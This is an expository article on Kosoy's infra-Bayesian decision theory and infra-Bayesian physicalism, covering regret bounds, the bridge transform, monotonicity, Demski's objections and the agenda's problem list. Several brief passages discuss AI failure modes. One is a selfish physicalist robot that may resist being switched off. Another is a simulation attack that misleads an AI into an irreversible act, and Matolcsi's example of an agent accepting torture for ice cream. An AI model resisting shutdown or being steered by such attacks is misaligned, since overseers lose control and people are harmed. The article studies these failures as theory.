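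If Murphy makes $m$ harmful false predictions, at most $\alpha^m$ of the probability remains, so the loss is at most $\alpha^m$. The $m$ bad rounds also add at most $1-\gamma^m$ to the average loss, because no round can lose more than 1. Murphy can therefore increase the agent's loss by no more than the smaller of these two numbers. With $\alpha=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, which gives an effective lifespan of 100,000 rounds, he can add at most about 0.005, by making roughly 530 false predictions. This maximum goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

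*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that contains Gelb's essay, summarizes the result as showing that infra-Bayesian decision theory is optimal on problems where the evidential and causal theories fail. This is true of the examples except the noiseless transparent problem, but the claim holds only if the problem is pseudocausal and the agent has $M_\nu$ among its hypotheses. Under these conditions, if the agent achieves low regret on its whole hypothesis class, its behavior in the repeated problem must approach the best policy. The theorem does not supply an algorithm that achieves low regret.

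Kosoy has pointed out that simple algorithms exist if slow learning is acceptable. When nothing carries over from one round to the next, an agent can treat each policy as a single option and use a standard method for choosing among options whose payoffs an adversary controls. This is slow because there are so many policies to try, more than a million with 20 possible observations and two actions. She considers it blind trial and error that misses the point of having hypotheses about the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that plans with infra-Bayesian beliefs in small Newcomb-like games.

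Functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, recommends the best policy in all of these examples, including the transparent problem that infra-Bayesianism gets wrong. Gelb describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that it can run as code in a learning agent. Functional decision theory requires the agent to work out what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different output, and nobody has a general method for this. Gelb's agent doesn't need one, because the hypothesis already covers every prediction Murphy might make.

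### Learnability as a test of fairness

Decision theorists had long argued about which problems are fair tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a precursor of functional decision theory, imagined a predictor that rewards only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Such agents would earn the reward, but that does not make choosing alphabetically rational. Anyone who judges decision theories by the rewards their agents earn needs a rule that excludes such problems.

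Kosoy proposes that pseudocausality should be part of the rule. Going beyond it, she argues, means expecting an agent to follow its optimal policy even after an observation that its assumptions completely rule out, which she calls being "too updateless". An agent that learns cannot do this, because it must discard any hypothesis that rules out what it has observed and act on the others.

Kosoy openly accepts that this can make an agent reflectively inconsistent, meaning that it wishes, on reflection, that it had decided in some other way. In the transparent problem, an infra-Bayesian agent that takes both boxes would have been better off if it had committed beforehand to taking only a full box. As Kosoy described his view, Garrabrant considers reflective consistency important enough to give up Bayesian updating for it. Kosoy agrees that the two conflict and that Bayesian updating must be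 partly given up, but she considers learnability important enough to sacrifice reflective consistency wherever pseudocausality fails.

In their survey, Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, and they use puzzles to test the answer. Kosoy instead decides whether a puzzle counts as a test of a decision theory by asking whether an agent could have learned to solve it. Newcomb-like problems matter to her because ordinary reinforcement learning can fail in them.

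The critic of the Nirvana trick still expected a good learning agent to solve the transparent problem. Kosoy replied that there was probably a theorem showing this is impossible. But neither she nor Appel had proved one, and the transparent problem is a poor candidate for such a theorem. In Gelb's model, Omega foresees the policy for the current round. A player that tried each of the four policies for a while would find the second box full whenever it was disposed to take only that box, and so would learn the best policy. Bell and colleagues mention earlier results of this kind, in which learners that assign values to whole policies rather than to single actions converge on the policy with the highest expected reward.

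The translation into a set of ordinary environments therefore fails for the transparent problem. That may be a good reason to set the problem aside in a theory that uses such sets, since trying every policy is hopeless when there are many, but it is a weaker reason to call the problem unfair. Kosoy herself called the position debatable. She later added that agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory of naturalized induction that she and Appel published in 2021, would take one box in a repeated version of the transparent problem. Pseudocausality is not quite the right fairness condition for that theory, though she gave more complicated examples in which its agents would still depart from updateless decision theory.

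The exact boundary also has limited practical importance. Any real predictor makes mistakes, so arguably only idealized problems fail the test, but the number of rounds an agent needs is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If Omega wrongly fills the box once in a million rounds, the problem is pseudocausal and the theorem applies, yet Murphy can keep up the false prediction for hundreds of thousands of rounds with little risk. An agent that will play 1,000 rounds therefore gains almost nothing from the noise, and the theorem is of no practical use to the hitchhiker, who will probably be stranded in the desert only once.

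### Demski's objections

Before infra-Bayesianism existed, when Kosoy was still using incomplete models, Demski had pressed her on problems that occur only once. He described a Newcomb-like game in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor will do. If the game repeats and the agent cares about the future, it has a reason to take one box, since the predictor will learn from its behavior. If the agent cares mostly about the current round, or expects this to be the last such problem it meets, it loses that reason and takes both boxes. The predictor predicts this, and the agent ends up with less money than a player who could be relied on to take one.

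Kosoy answered that if the first round matters most, and the predictor's first guess is already fixed, then taking both boxes is best. Demski agreed about a fixed guess, but he had in mind a predictor that has the agent's source code and can predict well from the start because it has reasoned about similar cases. Kosoy asked how the agent could know this. She argued that it would have to find out, for example by meeting many predictors one after another, and would then learn that taking one box makes predictors cooperate. The agents that interest her start out ignorant, so they have to value the future enough to have time to learn.

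Demski replied that the agent could learn by thinking. Before acting, it could spend part of its time practicing on small problems of the same type, and notice that it often does better by deciding early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. It could then commit to taking one box without ever having played the real game.

Kosoy found this reasonable and showed how to express it in her framework. She considered an agent that can run programs as well as act, and learns from their results. On each round it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a predictor, which can simulate the agent as long as the agent runs no program that takes too much computation for the predictor. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent avoids such programs and cooperates. This hypothesis guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation. The agent could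 also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's internal state, but that hypothesis doesn't determine what the state will be, so it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection. Because the vaguer hypothesis guarantees a higher payoff, the agent converges on cooperation.

Her construction still uses repeated rounds, so Demski's case of a single last problem remains open. Gelb's results help only partly. Given the right hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box, refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger even if each problem occurs once, but an agent facing an unfamiliar predictor for the first time still needs some way to get that hypothesis. Kosoy has suggested that literal repetition isn't necessary if the agent gathers enough information over time to become confident about what game it is in. That would cover a person who has dealt with many people and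 now meets the driver in the desert, though the theorem covers only repeated rounds. Kosoy had also suggested that an agent might handle some problems that aren't learnable by committing to a choice in advance, but she wasn't sure that a theory should require this.

In a later exchange about counterfactuals, Demski raised the Troll Bridge, a puzzle of his own. A troll will blow up a bridge if an agent's reason for crossing it is an inconsistency in the agent's logic. An agent that decides by proving things about its actions can prove that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't cross, although a sensible agent could have crossed safely. Demski thought a meaningful solution has to come from an agent that respects logic, meaning one that assigns probability 1 to what it can prove in a reasonable number of steps and 0 to what it can refute. Infra-Bayesian agents don't do this, and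 he did not see how to make them do it.

Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly as a result. Demski said that he had none and did not expect to find one. He thought a learning agent would probably handle the Troll Bridge well, because it would eventually reject any hypothesis that misled it. He objected that this would not show what the correct reasoning is. A highly capable agent presumably uses logic somewhere in its thinking, and a theory that represents only its regret does not explain how that logic avoids the troll's trap.

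He did not claim that this understanding is probably necessary for making AI safe, only that the question is important to anyone interested in counterfactual reasoning. Kosoy suggested studying the Troll Bridge with a modal logic based on infra-Bayesian ideas, but did not know what the results would be. She also thought that the standards for good beliefs should be derived from the standards for good action. By that measure, an agent that crosses the bridge safely has solved the problem, even if no one can reconstruct its reasons.

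## 2021 to 2026: naturalized induction through infra-Bayesian physicalism

The infra-Bayesian agents that take one box or refuse a blackmailer are still modeled as separate from their world. Their hypotheses can be vague and can include predictors, but each one describes what the agent will observe if it follows a given policy. In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction in which a hypothesis describes the universe and the agent has to locate itself there. Some of the proofs are in Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021).

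### Simplicity measured at the sensors

Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are short. AIXI also prefers simple hypotheses, but it measures simplicity by the length of a program that turns its actions into its observations. For the warehouse robot, such a program has to contain the laws of physics plus a bridge rule, Demski and Garrabrant's bridging hypothesis, which turns the state of the universe into one camera's pixels. The bridge rule is probably longer than the laws. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this problem Cartesian privilege because the agent gives its own sensors a special place in the universe.

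In a second AXRP interview, Kosoy asked Filan (2022) to imagine that someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider a hypothesis in which ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, after which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value. This exception is short to state in terms of pixels. If it adds 15 bits, AIXI gives the hypothesis 1/32,768 of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing it sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. A physicist would give the hypothesis far less weight, because a law of nature that mentioned one particular camera would be enormously complicated.

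A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining that existence. People accept evolution partly because it explains how they came to exist, and they rely on it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

Cartesian privilege also makes agents vulnerable to the attack Kosoy worried about in 2018, in which a distant superintelligence simulates an AI's surroundings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described how the simulators could convince the AI that it is in their simulation. They can write its observations into something easy to locate in their own universe, such as the spins of certain electrons, so that the simulation hypothesis needs only a short bridge rule. If this makes that hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI considers it about 10³⁰ times as likely. The simulators can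 then use one false prediction to make the AI do something irreversible.

A defender of AIXI can reply that the agent has to learn the bridge rule only once. Solomonoff's predictor learns a thousand-bit rule after making about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical algorithms may make many more mistakes. For example, an agent guessing a 20-bit password may need a million attempts. They also point out that a malicious hypothesis can predict perfectly until a critical moment. This second answer is stronger because Solomonoff's guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not the harm a single mistake can do.

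### Hypotheses about physics and programs

Each hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism has a set $\Phi$ of possible physical histories of the universe. One hypothesis may describe these in terms of shelves and robots, another in terms of atoms or quantum fields. All hypotheses share a second set, $\Gamma$, whose elements Kosoy and Appel call computational universes. A computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration. For example, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 prints 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. Only one computational universe is correct for every program, but a small agent can't work out which. Programs that never halt also get an output, which causes no problem because no physical event could contradict it.

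A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about programs and physics, including how they are linked. Formally, it is a supracontribution on $\Gamma\times\Phi$, the kind of set Gelb used for Newcomb-like problems, with at least one member that is a full probability distribution. For example, if a computer in the warehouse multiplies 7 by 9 and prints the answer, $\Theta$ excludes every combination in which the printed number differs from the program's output.

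### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel count a universe as running a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform applies this test to a hypothesis. It extends each pair of a computational universe $\gamma$ and a physical history $x$ with a set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ of the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If all members of $\alpha$ agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program. If nobody ever multiplies 7 by 9, whether on a calculator, in their head or by arranging boxes in a 7-by-9 grid, then $\alpha$ contains some computational universes in which the answer is 63 and others in which it is 42.

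Let $\theta$ assign probabilities to triples $(\gamma,\alpha,x)$. It belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions. It must give positive probability only to triples with $\gamma\in\alpha$, and for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself, the contribution

$$\theta_s(\gamma',x)=\sum_{\substack{(\gamma,\alpha):\ s(\gamma)=\gamma',\ \gamma'\in\alpha}}\theta(\gamma,\alpha,x)$$

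must belong to $\Theta$. The function $s$ changes the outputs of programs in an arbitrary way. The sum discards any case in which the new outputs contradict the physical facts in $\alpha$, and what remains has to be something the hypothesis allows. For a single triple, the rule is that $(\gamma,\alpha,x)$ is allowed exactly when $\Theta$ allows $(\gamma',x)$ for every $\gamma'$ in $\alpha$.

Take a universe with one program, P, which outputs 0 or 1, and one screen, which shows 0 or 1. The agent has no information about which value P outputs.

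| Hypothesis | Allowed pairs (output, screen) | Possible sets α | Is P running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows P's output | (0,0), (1,1) | {0} or {1} | Certainly |
| The screen always shows 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | {0}, {1} or {0,1} | Possibly |

Under the first hypothesis, the set {0,1} fails the test. If the screen shows 0, changing the output to 1 would give the pair (1,0), which is inconsistent with the hypothesis. Under the second hypothesis, nothing on the screen depends on P, so {0,1} passes. The smaller sets pass too, so the agent cannot conclude that P isn't running.

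Now suppose that the screen shows P's output correctly only 90% of the time. This is the same as a screen that copies the output 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The bridge transform allows a probability of at most 0.2 that P is not running. In general, this maximum is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, one for each possible output of P.

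Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so the agent transforms each one separately and then mixes the results using its prior weights $\zeta_i$. Mixing first could destroy information. If a screen shows P's output under one hypothesis and the opposite of that output under another, P certainly runs under each. But in an even mixture of the two, the screen reveals nothing about P.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to a toy agent, consisting of a policy and a memory tape, in a quantum universe. Each measurable quantity follows the usual quantum probabilities, with Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. The universe behaves as if it runs as few computations as those probabilities permit. When the work was still preliminary, Kosoy told Filan she believed this approach reproduced the ordinary predictions of quantum mechanics.

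### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent locates itself by its source code. Let $G$ be the program that takes the agent's history of actions and observations and returns its next action. If the universe runs $G$ on a history $h$, the agent exists in that universe and has experienced $h$. A program can obtain its own source code through a technique called quining, so the agent does not need a bridge rule to find itself.

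Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a crossing with a light that is red or green, and its program $G$ returns "go" or "stop" for each color. $G(\text{red})$ and $G(\text{green})$ count as two programs with two possible outputs each, so there are four computational universes. The universe (stop, go) is the one where the robot stops at red and goes at green.

| Universe | Physical history | Largest set α | Robot exists and sees |
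|---|---|---|---|
| One robot at a red light | It stays still | (stop, go), (stop, stop) | Red |
| Robots at both lights | The one at red stays, the one at green moves | (stop, go) | Red and green |
| No robot | Nothing moves | All four | Possibly nothing |

In the first universe, the robot's motion would be different if $G(\text{red})$ were different, but nothing depends on $G(\text{green})$. The robot therefore predicts what it will see by working out which of its possible decisions affect the universe.

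Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the need to explain which lump of matter is the robot. The towel hypothesis becomes extremely improbable, because a law of physics that mentions this robot's experiences has to specify the robot, which adds roughly the length of its source code to the law's description. Theories of the robot's origin gain weight, because a universe that makes the robot's existence likely has a large influence on its choice of policy, while a universe with no copy of the robot has none. A universe that runs the robot on every possible history usually has little influence too, since everything happens there whatever the robot decides. The simulators can still attack, but Kosoy and Appel expect that the attack would no longer have an overwhelming advantage.

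Infra-Bayesian physicalism also gives a definite answer to the problem of copies in Demski and Garrabrant's list, which is that ten robots with identical histories count the same as one. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what counts as a separate copy. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are if the servers stand side by side, if a single computer does every calculation twice to catch errors, or if its wires are thicker.

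### Counterfactuals over policies

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent asks what would follow if $G$ produced the actions that $\pi$ recommends. It keeps only the members of the transformed hypothesis that assign zero probability to anything incompatible with $\pi$, then takes the worst expected loss among them. As long as the hypothesis leaves the agent's output open, this avoids the 0/0 that arises when an agent certain it will take the ten dollars conditions on taking the five.

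Deciding what counts as incompatible with $\pi$ is harder. The obvious rule requires $G$ to follow $\pi$ on every history. But someone could start up the robot's program with a false memory of a year in the warehouse, and the robot would have to take responsibility for what that copy does. It could then never rely on its memories, so it could never learn. Kosoy and Appel's rule applies only to histories that are real. Write $G_\gamma(h)$ for the action that $G$ returns on $h$ in the computational universe $\gamma$. Then

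$$C_\pi=\{(\gamma,\alpha):\ G_\gamma(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{ for every } h\in H_{\gamma\alpha}\}$$

A history $h$ belongs to $H_{\gamma\alpha}$ if it meets two conditions. First, the universe must have run $G$ on every earlier part of $h$, and $G$ must have returned the actions that $h$ records. Second, if the agent used a computer along the way, the results it remembers must match the true outputs in $\gamma$. Filan asked whether general anesthesia would break the history. It would not, because the history is a sequence of actions and observations that resumes where it stopped.

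With a loss function $\ell(\gamma,\alpha)$ between 0 and 1, the loss of a policy is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell]\ :\ \theta\in\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i),\ \operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq C_\pi\Big\}$$

where the sum runs over the hypotheses in the prior, with the physical states projected out. The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends.

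### Why ordinary probability fails

Under precise hypotheses, which each consist of a single probability distribution, nearly every program is always running. In the example of the screen that always shows 0, suppose the agent gives each of P's two outputs a probability of 1/2. Nothing depends on P, so it should be possible that P isn't running. Suppose we represent that possibility by putting a probability of 0.1 on the set {0,1} in cases where the output is 1. Changing the output to 0 in those cases gives output 0 a total probability of 0.6, but the hypothesis allows only 0.5. The only member of the transform whose probabilities add up to 1 therefore has P running with certainty. Kosoy's informal version is that if someone asks whether the universe is running 2+2, the answer is always yes, because there is no open alternative to 4.

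The counterfactuals also fail if the agent assigns probabilities to its own policies. If it gives a policy a probability of 1%, the members compatible with that policy carry at most 1% of the probability, so the policy's loss is at most 0.01. The missing 99% counts as a contradiction with no loss, much like Nirvana. The agent would therefore tend to choose whichever policy it thought it was least likely to follow. To avoid this, it needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior. Kosoy thinks this is to be expected, since an agent that is part of the universe cannot have a complete description of it.

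### Caring about computations

The loss function depends on which programs run and what they output, not on physical states. Kosoy and Appel could not define the loss on $\Phi$, because each hypothesis has a different $\Phi$. A robot that wants more diamond would need a rule for finding diamond in every version of physics, and such a rule has the same defects as the bridge rules they had just removed. For example, a hypothesis in which the fine-structure constant doubles whenever all the diamonds in the world are red would be only slightly more complex than one without that change.

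Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore assumes computationalism, the view that what matters about a physical process is the computation it carries out. A selfish agent cares about which histories the universe runs the agent's program on. An agent that cares about other people values the programs that represent them, or one program that represents a whole society. To maximize diamond, an agent first chooses a theory of physics in which diamond is well defined, then values universes whose computations include that physics with a lot of diamond in it. Kosoy and Appel worked this out in detail for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, but left theories of physics that involve chance as an open problem.

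This lets an agent care about things it never observes, and it lets us compare the values of agents with different sensors. The drawback is that the agent values a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. Filan described two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent could hardly prefer one to the other, and added that some people would find this objectionable and others liberating.

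### The monotonicity principle

In the table of screens, the agent could be certain that P was running but never that it wasn't. This holds for every hypothesis. If we replace a set $\alpha$ in any member $\theta$ of a bridge transform with a smaller set that still contains $\gamma$, the sum $\theta_s$ discards more cases, so it gets smaller or stays the same. Since $\Theta$ contains every smaller contribution, the altered $\theta$ also belongs to the transform. Smaller sets mean that more programs are running, so Murphy can always run additional programs.

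An agent that dislikes a program can therefore do nothing about it, since in the worst case the program is running anyway. Whatever loss function $\ell$ the designer writes, the agent behaves as if its loss function were

$$\ell_{\max}(\gamma,\alpha)=\max_{\gamma\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}\ell(\gamma,\alpha')$$

Under $\ell_{\max}$, running more programs can never increase the loss. This is the monotonicity principle.

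Kosoy told Filan that she wanted a transform with this property because any description of the universe may be a rough summary of a finer one. Tennis balls turn out to be made of atoms, and something beneath the quantum fields may be running programs nobody knows about. A finer description should narrow down which programs are running without contradicting the coarser one. If the agent had already concluded that a program wasn't running, a finer description could prove it wrong.

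The consequences clash with what most people value. The destruction of the whole universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for such an agent is

$$\ell_{\text{phys}}(\gamma,\alpha)=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\sqsupseteq h}\ \ell_0(d)$$

Here $h$ ranges over the histories the agent has actually lived through, $d$ over the complete lives that could continue $h$, and $\ell_0$ is the loss of a complete life. If one copy has a life with a loss of 0.9 and another has one with a loss of 0.1, the total is 0.1, because only the best-off copy counts. If the shelf crushes the only robot, its loss is that of the worst life that could have followed. In 2018, Kosoy could assign the "crushed" state a value that reflected the state of the rest of the world. A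 selfish physicalist robot must treat being crushed as the worst possible continuation, so it may resist being switched off.

### Matolcsi's objection and Kosoy's doubts

Matolcsi gives an example in which an agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Suppose the loss is 0.90 if the torture happens without the ice cream, 0.89 if both happen, and 0.10 if neither does.

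| Choice | If the torture happens only when the agent causes it | In Murphy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Accept | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The agent accepts because, if it refuses, Murphy can still run the same torture out of sight but has no reason to supply the ice cream.

Matolcsi argues that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, not only from the physicalist version. His argument needs one extra assumption, that the badness of torturing $n$ perfect copies of a person grows more slowly than $n$. He finds this reasonable, and Kosoy's theory relies on a much stronger version, in which identical copies don't count at all. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about places it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes they already contain vast numbers of tortured copies of the victim. If badness grows as the square root of the number of copies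 and there are already a trillion, one more adds only 0.0000005 times as much as the first. An ordinary Bayesian might also suspect that a large universe contains many tortures, but would see no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

Kosoy replied that the argument requires Knightian uncertainty that allows anything to be running somewhere, which infra-Bayesianism alone doesn't require. She had built this into the physicalist theory to allow finer descriptions, which she conjectures are important for learning, and she acknowledged that nobody knows whether it is necessary. Her reply is logically correct, but the usual defense of Murphy doesn't help much here. An agent can learn a law that limits the frequency of strokes because it can observe strokes, but no observation supports a law about what the insides of quarks are computing, so a designer would have to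 put such a law into the prior.

Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and a year after publication she considered its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel had listed four possible responses, with the most plausible first. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since it took people centuries to stop treating their own minds as special. The formalism may be wrong. People may prefer death to some fates because they are never entirely sure that death is the end. Finally, one could accept the consequences.

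Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm an AI could do if it learned a person's values and then applied the monotonic version of them. They thought the result would usually be close to what the person wanted, because an AI rarely has to choose between the end of everything and something worse. But an AI compromising between several users might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. The monotonic version of Bob's values would not account for how bad he thinks they are. Matolcsi strongly opposes relying on the hope that such an AI would be too busy creating happiness to create much suffering.

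Kosoy also proposes an AI that treats its user, but not itself, as privileged. Each hypothesis includes a rule for finding the user's actions and observations in the physical world, and the loss depends on those, with no monotonicity constraint. This brings back bridge rules, so the AI could again believe a simulation hypothesis. Kosoy considers that acceptable because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling.

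### The conservative bridge transform

Kosoy later removed the monotonicity principle, as Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains. The new theory starts with computationalist hypotheses, which are beliefs about $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ alone. Every pair that a hypothesis allows must satisfy $\gamma\in\alpha$, as before, and the hypothesis must also allow every other member of $\alpha$ with the same $\alpha$. For example, a hypothesis that allows computational universe 1 with the set {1,2,3} must also allow universes 2 and 3 with that set. An agent therefore cannot be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something carries out the multiplication. It also follows that if a program has only two possible outputs, and its output determines whether a second program runs, then the first program must be running.

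To obtain such a hypothesis from a theory of physics, Kosoy uses the conservative bridge transform. It starts with the original transform, now called the liberal one, and keeps only its maximal members, whose sets $\alpha$ cannot be made larger. It then adds whatever the conditions on computationalist hypotheses require. In effect, a program doesn't run unless the physics requires it to. For the screen that always shows 0, only the set {0,1} remains, so the agent is certain that P isn't running. In Matolcsi's example, the agent can compare 0.10 with 0.89 and refuses. The conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which particular programs are certainly not running. A selfish agent also no longer has to care only about its best-off copy.

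This change gives up the property that monotonicity was meant to protect. Suppose the agent learns that P's output is 0 but nothing about the screen. Only the pair (0,0) is left, so the only possible set is {0}, and the agent goes from being certain that P isn't running to being certain that it is. Under the liberal transform, {0} was possible from the beginning. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal members but rejected the idea because it spoiled the treatment of finer descriptions and would probably interfere with learning. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges the loss in a footnote. Kosoy also thinks the old principle still contains some truth about learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that it isn't.

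She has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism. "Physicalism" had become misleading because, in the theory, a description of the physical world has no meaning until combined with beliefs about computable mathematics. She thought "infra-Bayesian" could also confuse people, since the framework combines Bayesian ideas with frequentist guarantees, which hold for each possible truth and not only on average. Among existing philosophical views, she considers the theory closest to ontic structural realism, which treats structure as the basic reality, and to Luciano Floridi's information realism.

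### What has become of regret

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no counterpart to AIXI. The loss of a policy depends on where the universe runs the agent's program, so the best policy depends on which program is asking. AIXI cannot ask at all, because it is uncomputable and has no source code of finite length. One could search for an ideal program that follows the best policy for itself, but the search is circular and may have no solution. Kosoy and Appel instead give each program a score. Let $G^*$ be the policy that program $G$ actually follows, and let $\xi$ be a probability distribution over policies, preferably one that favors simple ones. The score is

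$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi)\le\mathcal{L}(G^*)\big]$$

If only one in 1,024 randomly drawn policies does at least as well as $G^*$, the program scores 10. Since $G^*$ is itself one of the policies that do at least as well, the score is finite if $\xi$ gives every computable policy positive probability. Kosoy and Appel expect, but have not proved, that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist once the theory covers unlimited time, since a program can read its own code and search for a nearly optimal policy.

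The score measures how well a program does given its prior, not whether the program would learn. The learning-theoretic agenda requires a regret bound to show that, and the 2021 theory had none. Kosoy and Appel did show how to translate any ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis without predictors into a physicalist one in which every policy of a selfish agent has the same loss, and therefore the same regret. But this result concerns worlds that already have a boundary between agent and environment, where physicalism isn't needed. If the agent has a computer, the result also requires that the computer's programs have no connection to the agent. With predictors the translation can fail, because a predictor that simulates a selfish agent thereby runs it, and the agent may count what happens in the simulation as its own experience.

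Kosoy told Filan she expected a bound to be provable for cases where an experiment could reveal which universe the agent is in at almost no loss. The agent should then do about as well as if it had known from the start. She expected the same when a computation could settle a mathematical question at almost no loss. Such theorems would also support the rule that the agent is responsible only for real histories. Kosoy and Appel called that rule tentative because they had only one result supporting it, which showed that the rule doesn't depend on what a policy would do in impossible situations. Kosoy spent most of the following year on regret bounds for infra-bandits and made little progress on physicalism. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* described the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest gap in the theory, which still needed a definition of regret that allows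 agents to learn.

Kosoy has proposed such a definition. She starts from the observation that traps make it impossible, in general, to learn which physical universe one is in. Mathematics is safer, because an agent with enough computing power can test hypotheses about programs by running them, as long as it ignores the side effects. Her agent has three parts. A Simulator runs computational experiments, a Learner chooses the experiments and writes a program, and a Controller then runs that program in the world. Let $\mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu)$ be the loss when the agent follows its learning method $\mu$ for training time $\tau$, and $\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi)$ the loss if it behaves differently at that last stage. Apart from an allowance for randomization, the condition for learning a hypothesis $\Theta$ about mathematics is

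$$\frac1N\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu)-\min_\pi\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi)\Big)\ \le\ \epsilon(\Theta,N)\cdot\frac1N\sum_{\tau<N}p_\tau$$

where $p_\tau$ is the probability that the agent exists and $\epsilon$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. Because of the factor $p_\tau$, regret has to be low among the universes that contain the agent. A hypothesis under which the agent almost never exists would otherwise permit almost any behavior.

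This is a desideratum, and Kosoy has not given an algorithm that provably meets it. It also changes what regret covers, because the agent learns which mathematical hypothesis is true but handles physics by planning with a fixed prior over physical universes. If the agent faces the panel whose two buttons lead to Heaven and Hell, it presses whichever button its prior makes more likely to lead to Heaven. Taylor recommended the same thing in 2018. Kosoy's own objection was that success should not be a coincidence, and her new definition places no condition on the physical prior that would answer it.

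## 2023: the agenda's problem list beside the embedded agency list

By 2023, people often equated Kosoy's agenda with infra-Bayesianism. She wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* partly to correct this. It starts again from the weaknesses of AIXI and restates the whole programme as a list of problems, which readers can compare one by one with Demski and Garrabrant's.

People kept asking Kosoy why a particular problem on her list mattered for AI safety. Her general answer is that an AI lacking a given aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, while an AI that has it without anyone understanding why is probably misaligned. Demski and Garrabrant also decline to match each of their problems to a way an AI might fail. But they present their list as an intellectual puzzle, whereas Kosoy wants a theory complete enough to prove that an AI design is safe.

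### Five problems and one non-problem

Kosoy's first problem is computational limits. Capping the running time of AIXI's programs usually gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow to use. Tractable priors, such as those over worlds with few states, exclude traps, usually don't give more weight to simple hypotheses, and are not rich enough to describe reality. Even ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion combined states. Kosoy wants a "frugal universal prior", which would favor simple hypotheses, be rich enough for the real world, and contain only hypotheses whose best policy an agent can find quickly. She thinks deep learning may already approximate such a prior. However, she gives the study of deep learning low priority because many academics work on it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable before it is safe.

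The second problem is frequentist guarantees, such as regret bounds, which hold in each environment of a class. Kosoy lists traps, non-realizability and the presence of other agents among the obstacles. Demski and Garrabrant describe the reflective oracle as "a very general solution" to part of the last obstacle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents with access to it can include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy objects that many such devices are possible and all the agents must use the same one, so someone has to coordinate their designs in advance.

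Value ontology is the problem of stating goals about things the agent doesn't observe. AIXI's goals concern only its own percepts, but a person can care about how many people have malaria. One could replace the unobserved quantity with its expected value given the observations, but Kosoy objects that a guarantee should apply to the universe the agent is actually in, and the expected value blends several universes. If the warehouse robot gives equal chances to a sealed crate holding 100 diamonds and holding none, the expected number is 50, which is wrong in both cases. Agents with different sensors also have no natural shared prior, so this method gives no way to say that two of them want the same thing.

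The fourth problem is Cartesian privilege, which infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses. The fifth is descriptive agent theory, the problem of determining which systems are agents and what they want without assuming a goal beforehand. This is hard because any behavior is optimal for some goal. A rock, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same problem with the example of helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if asked the right questions.

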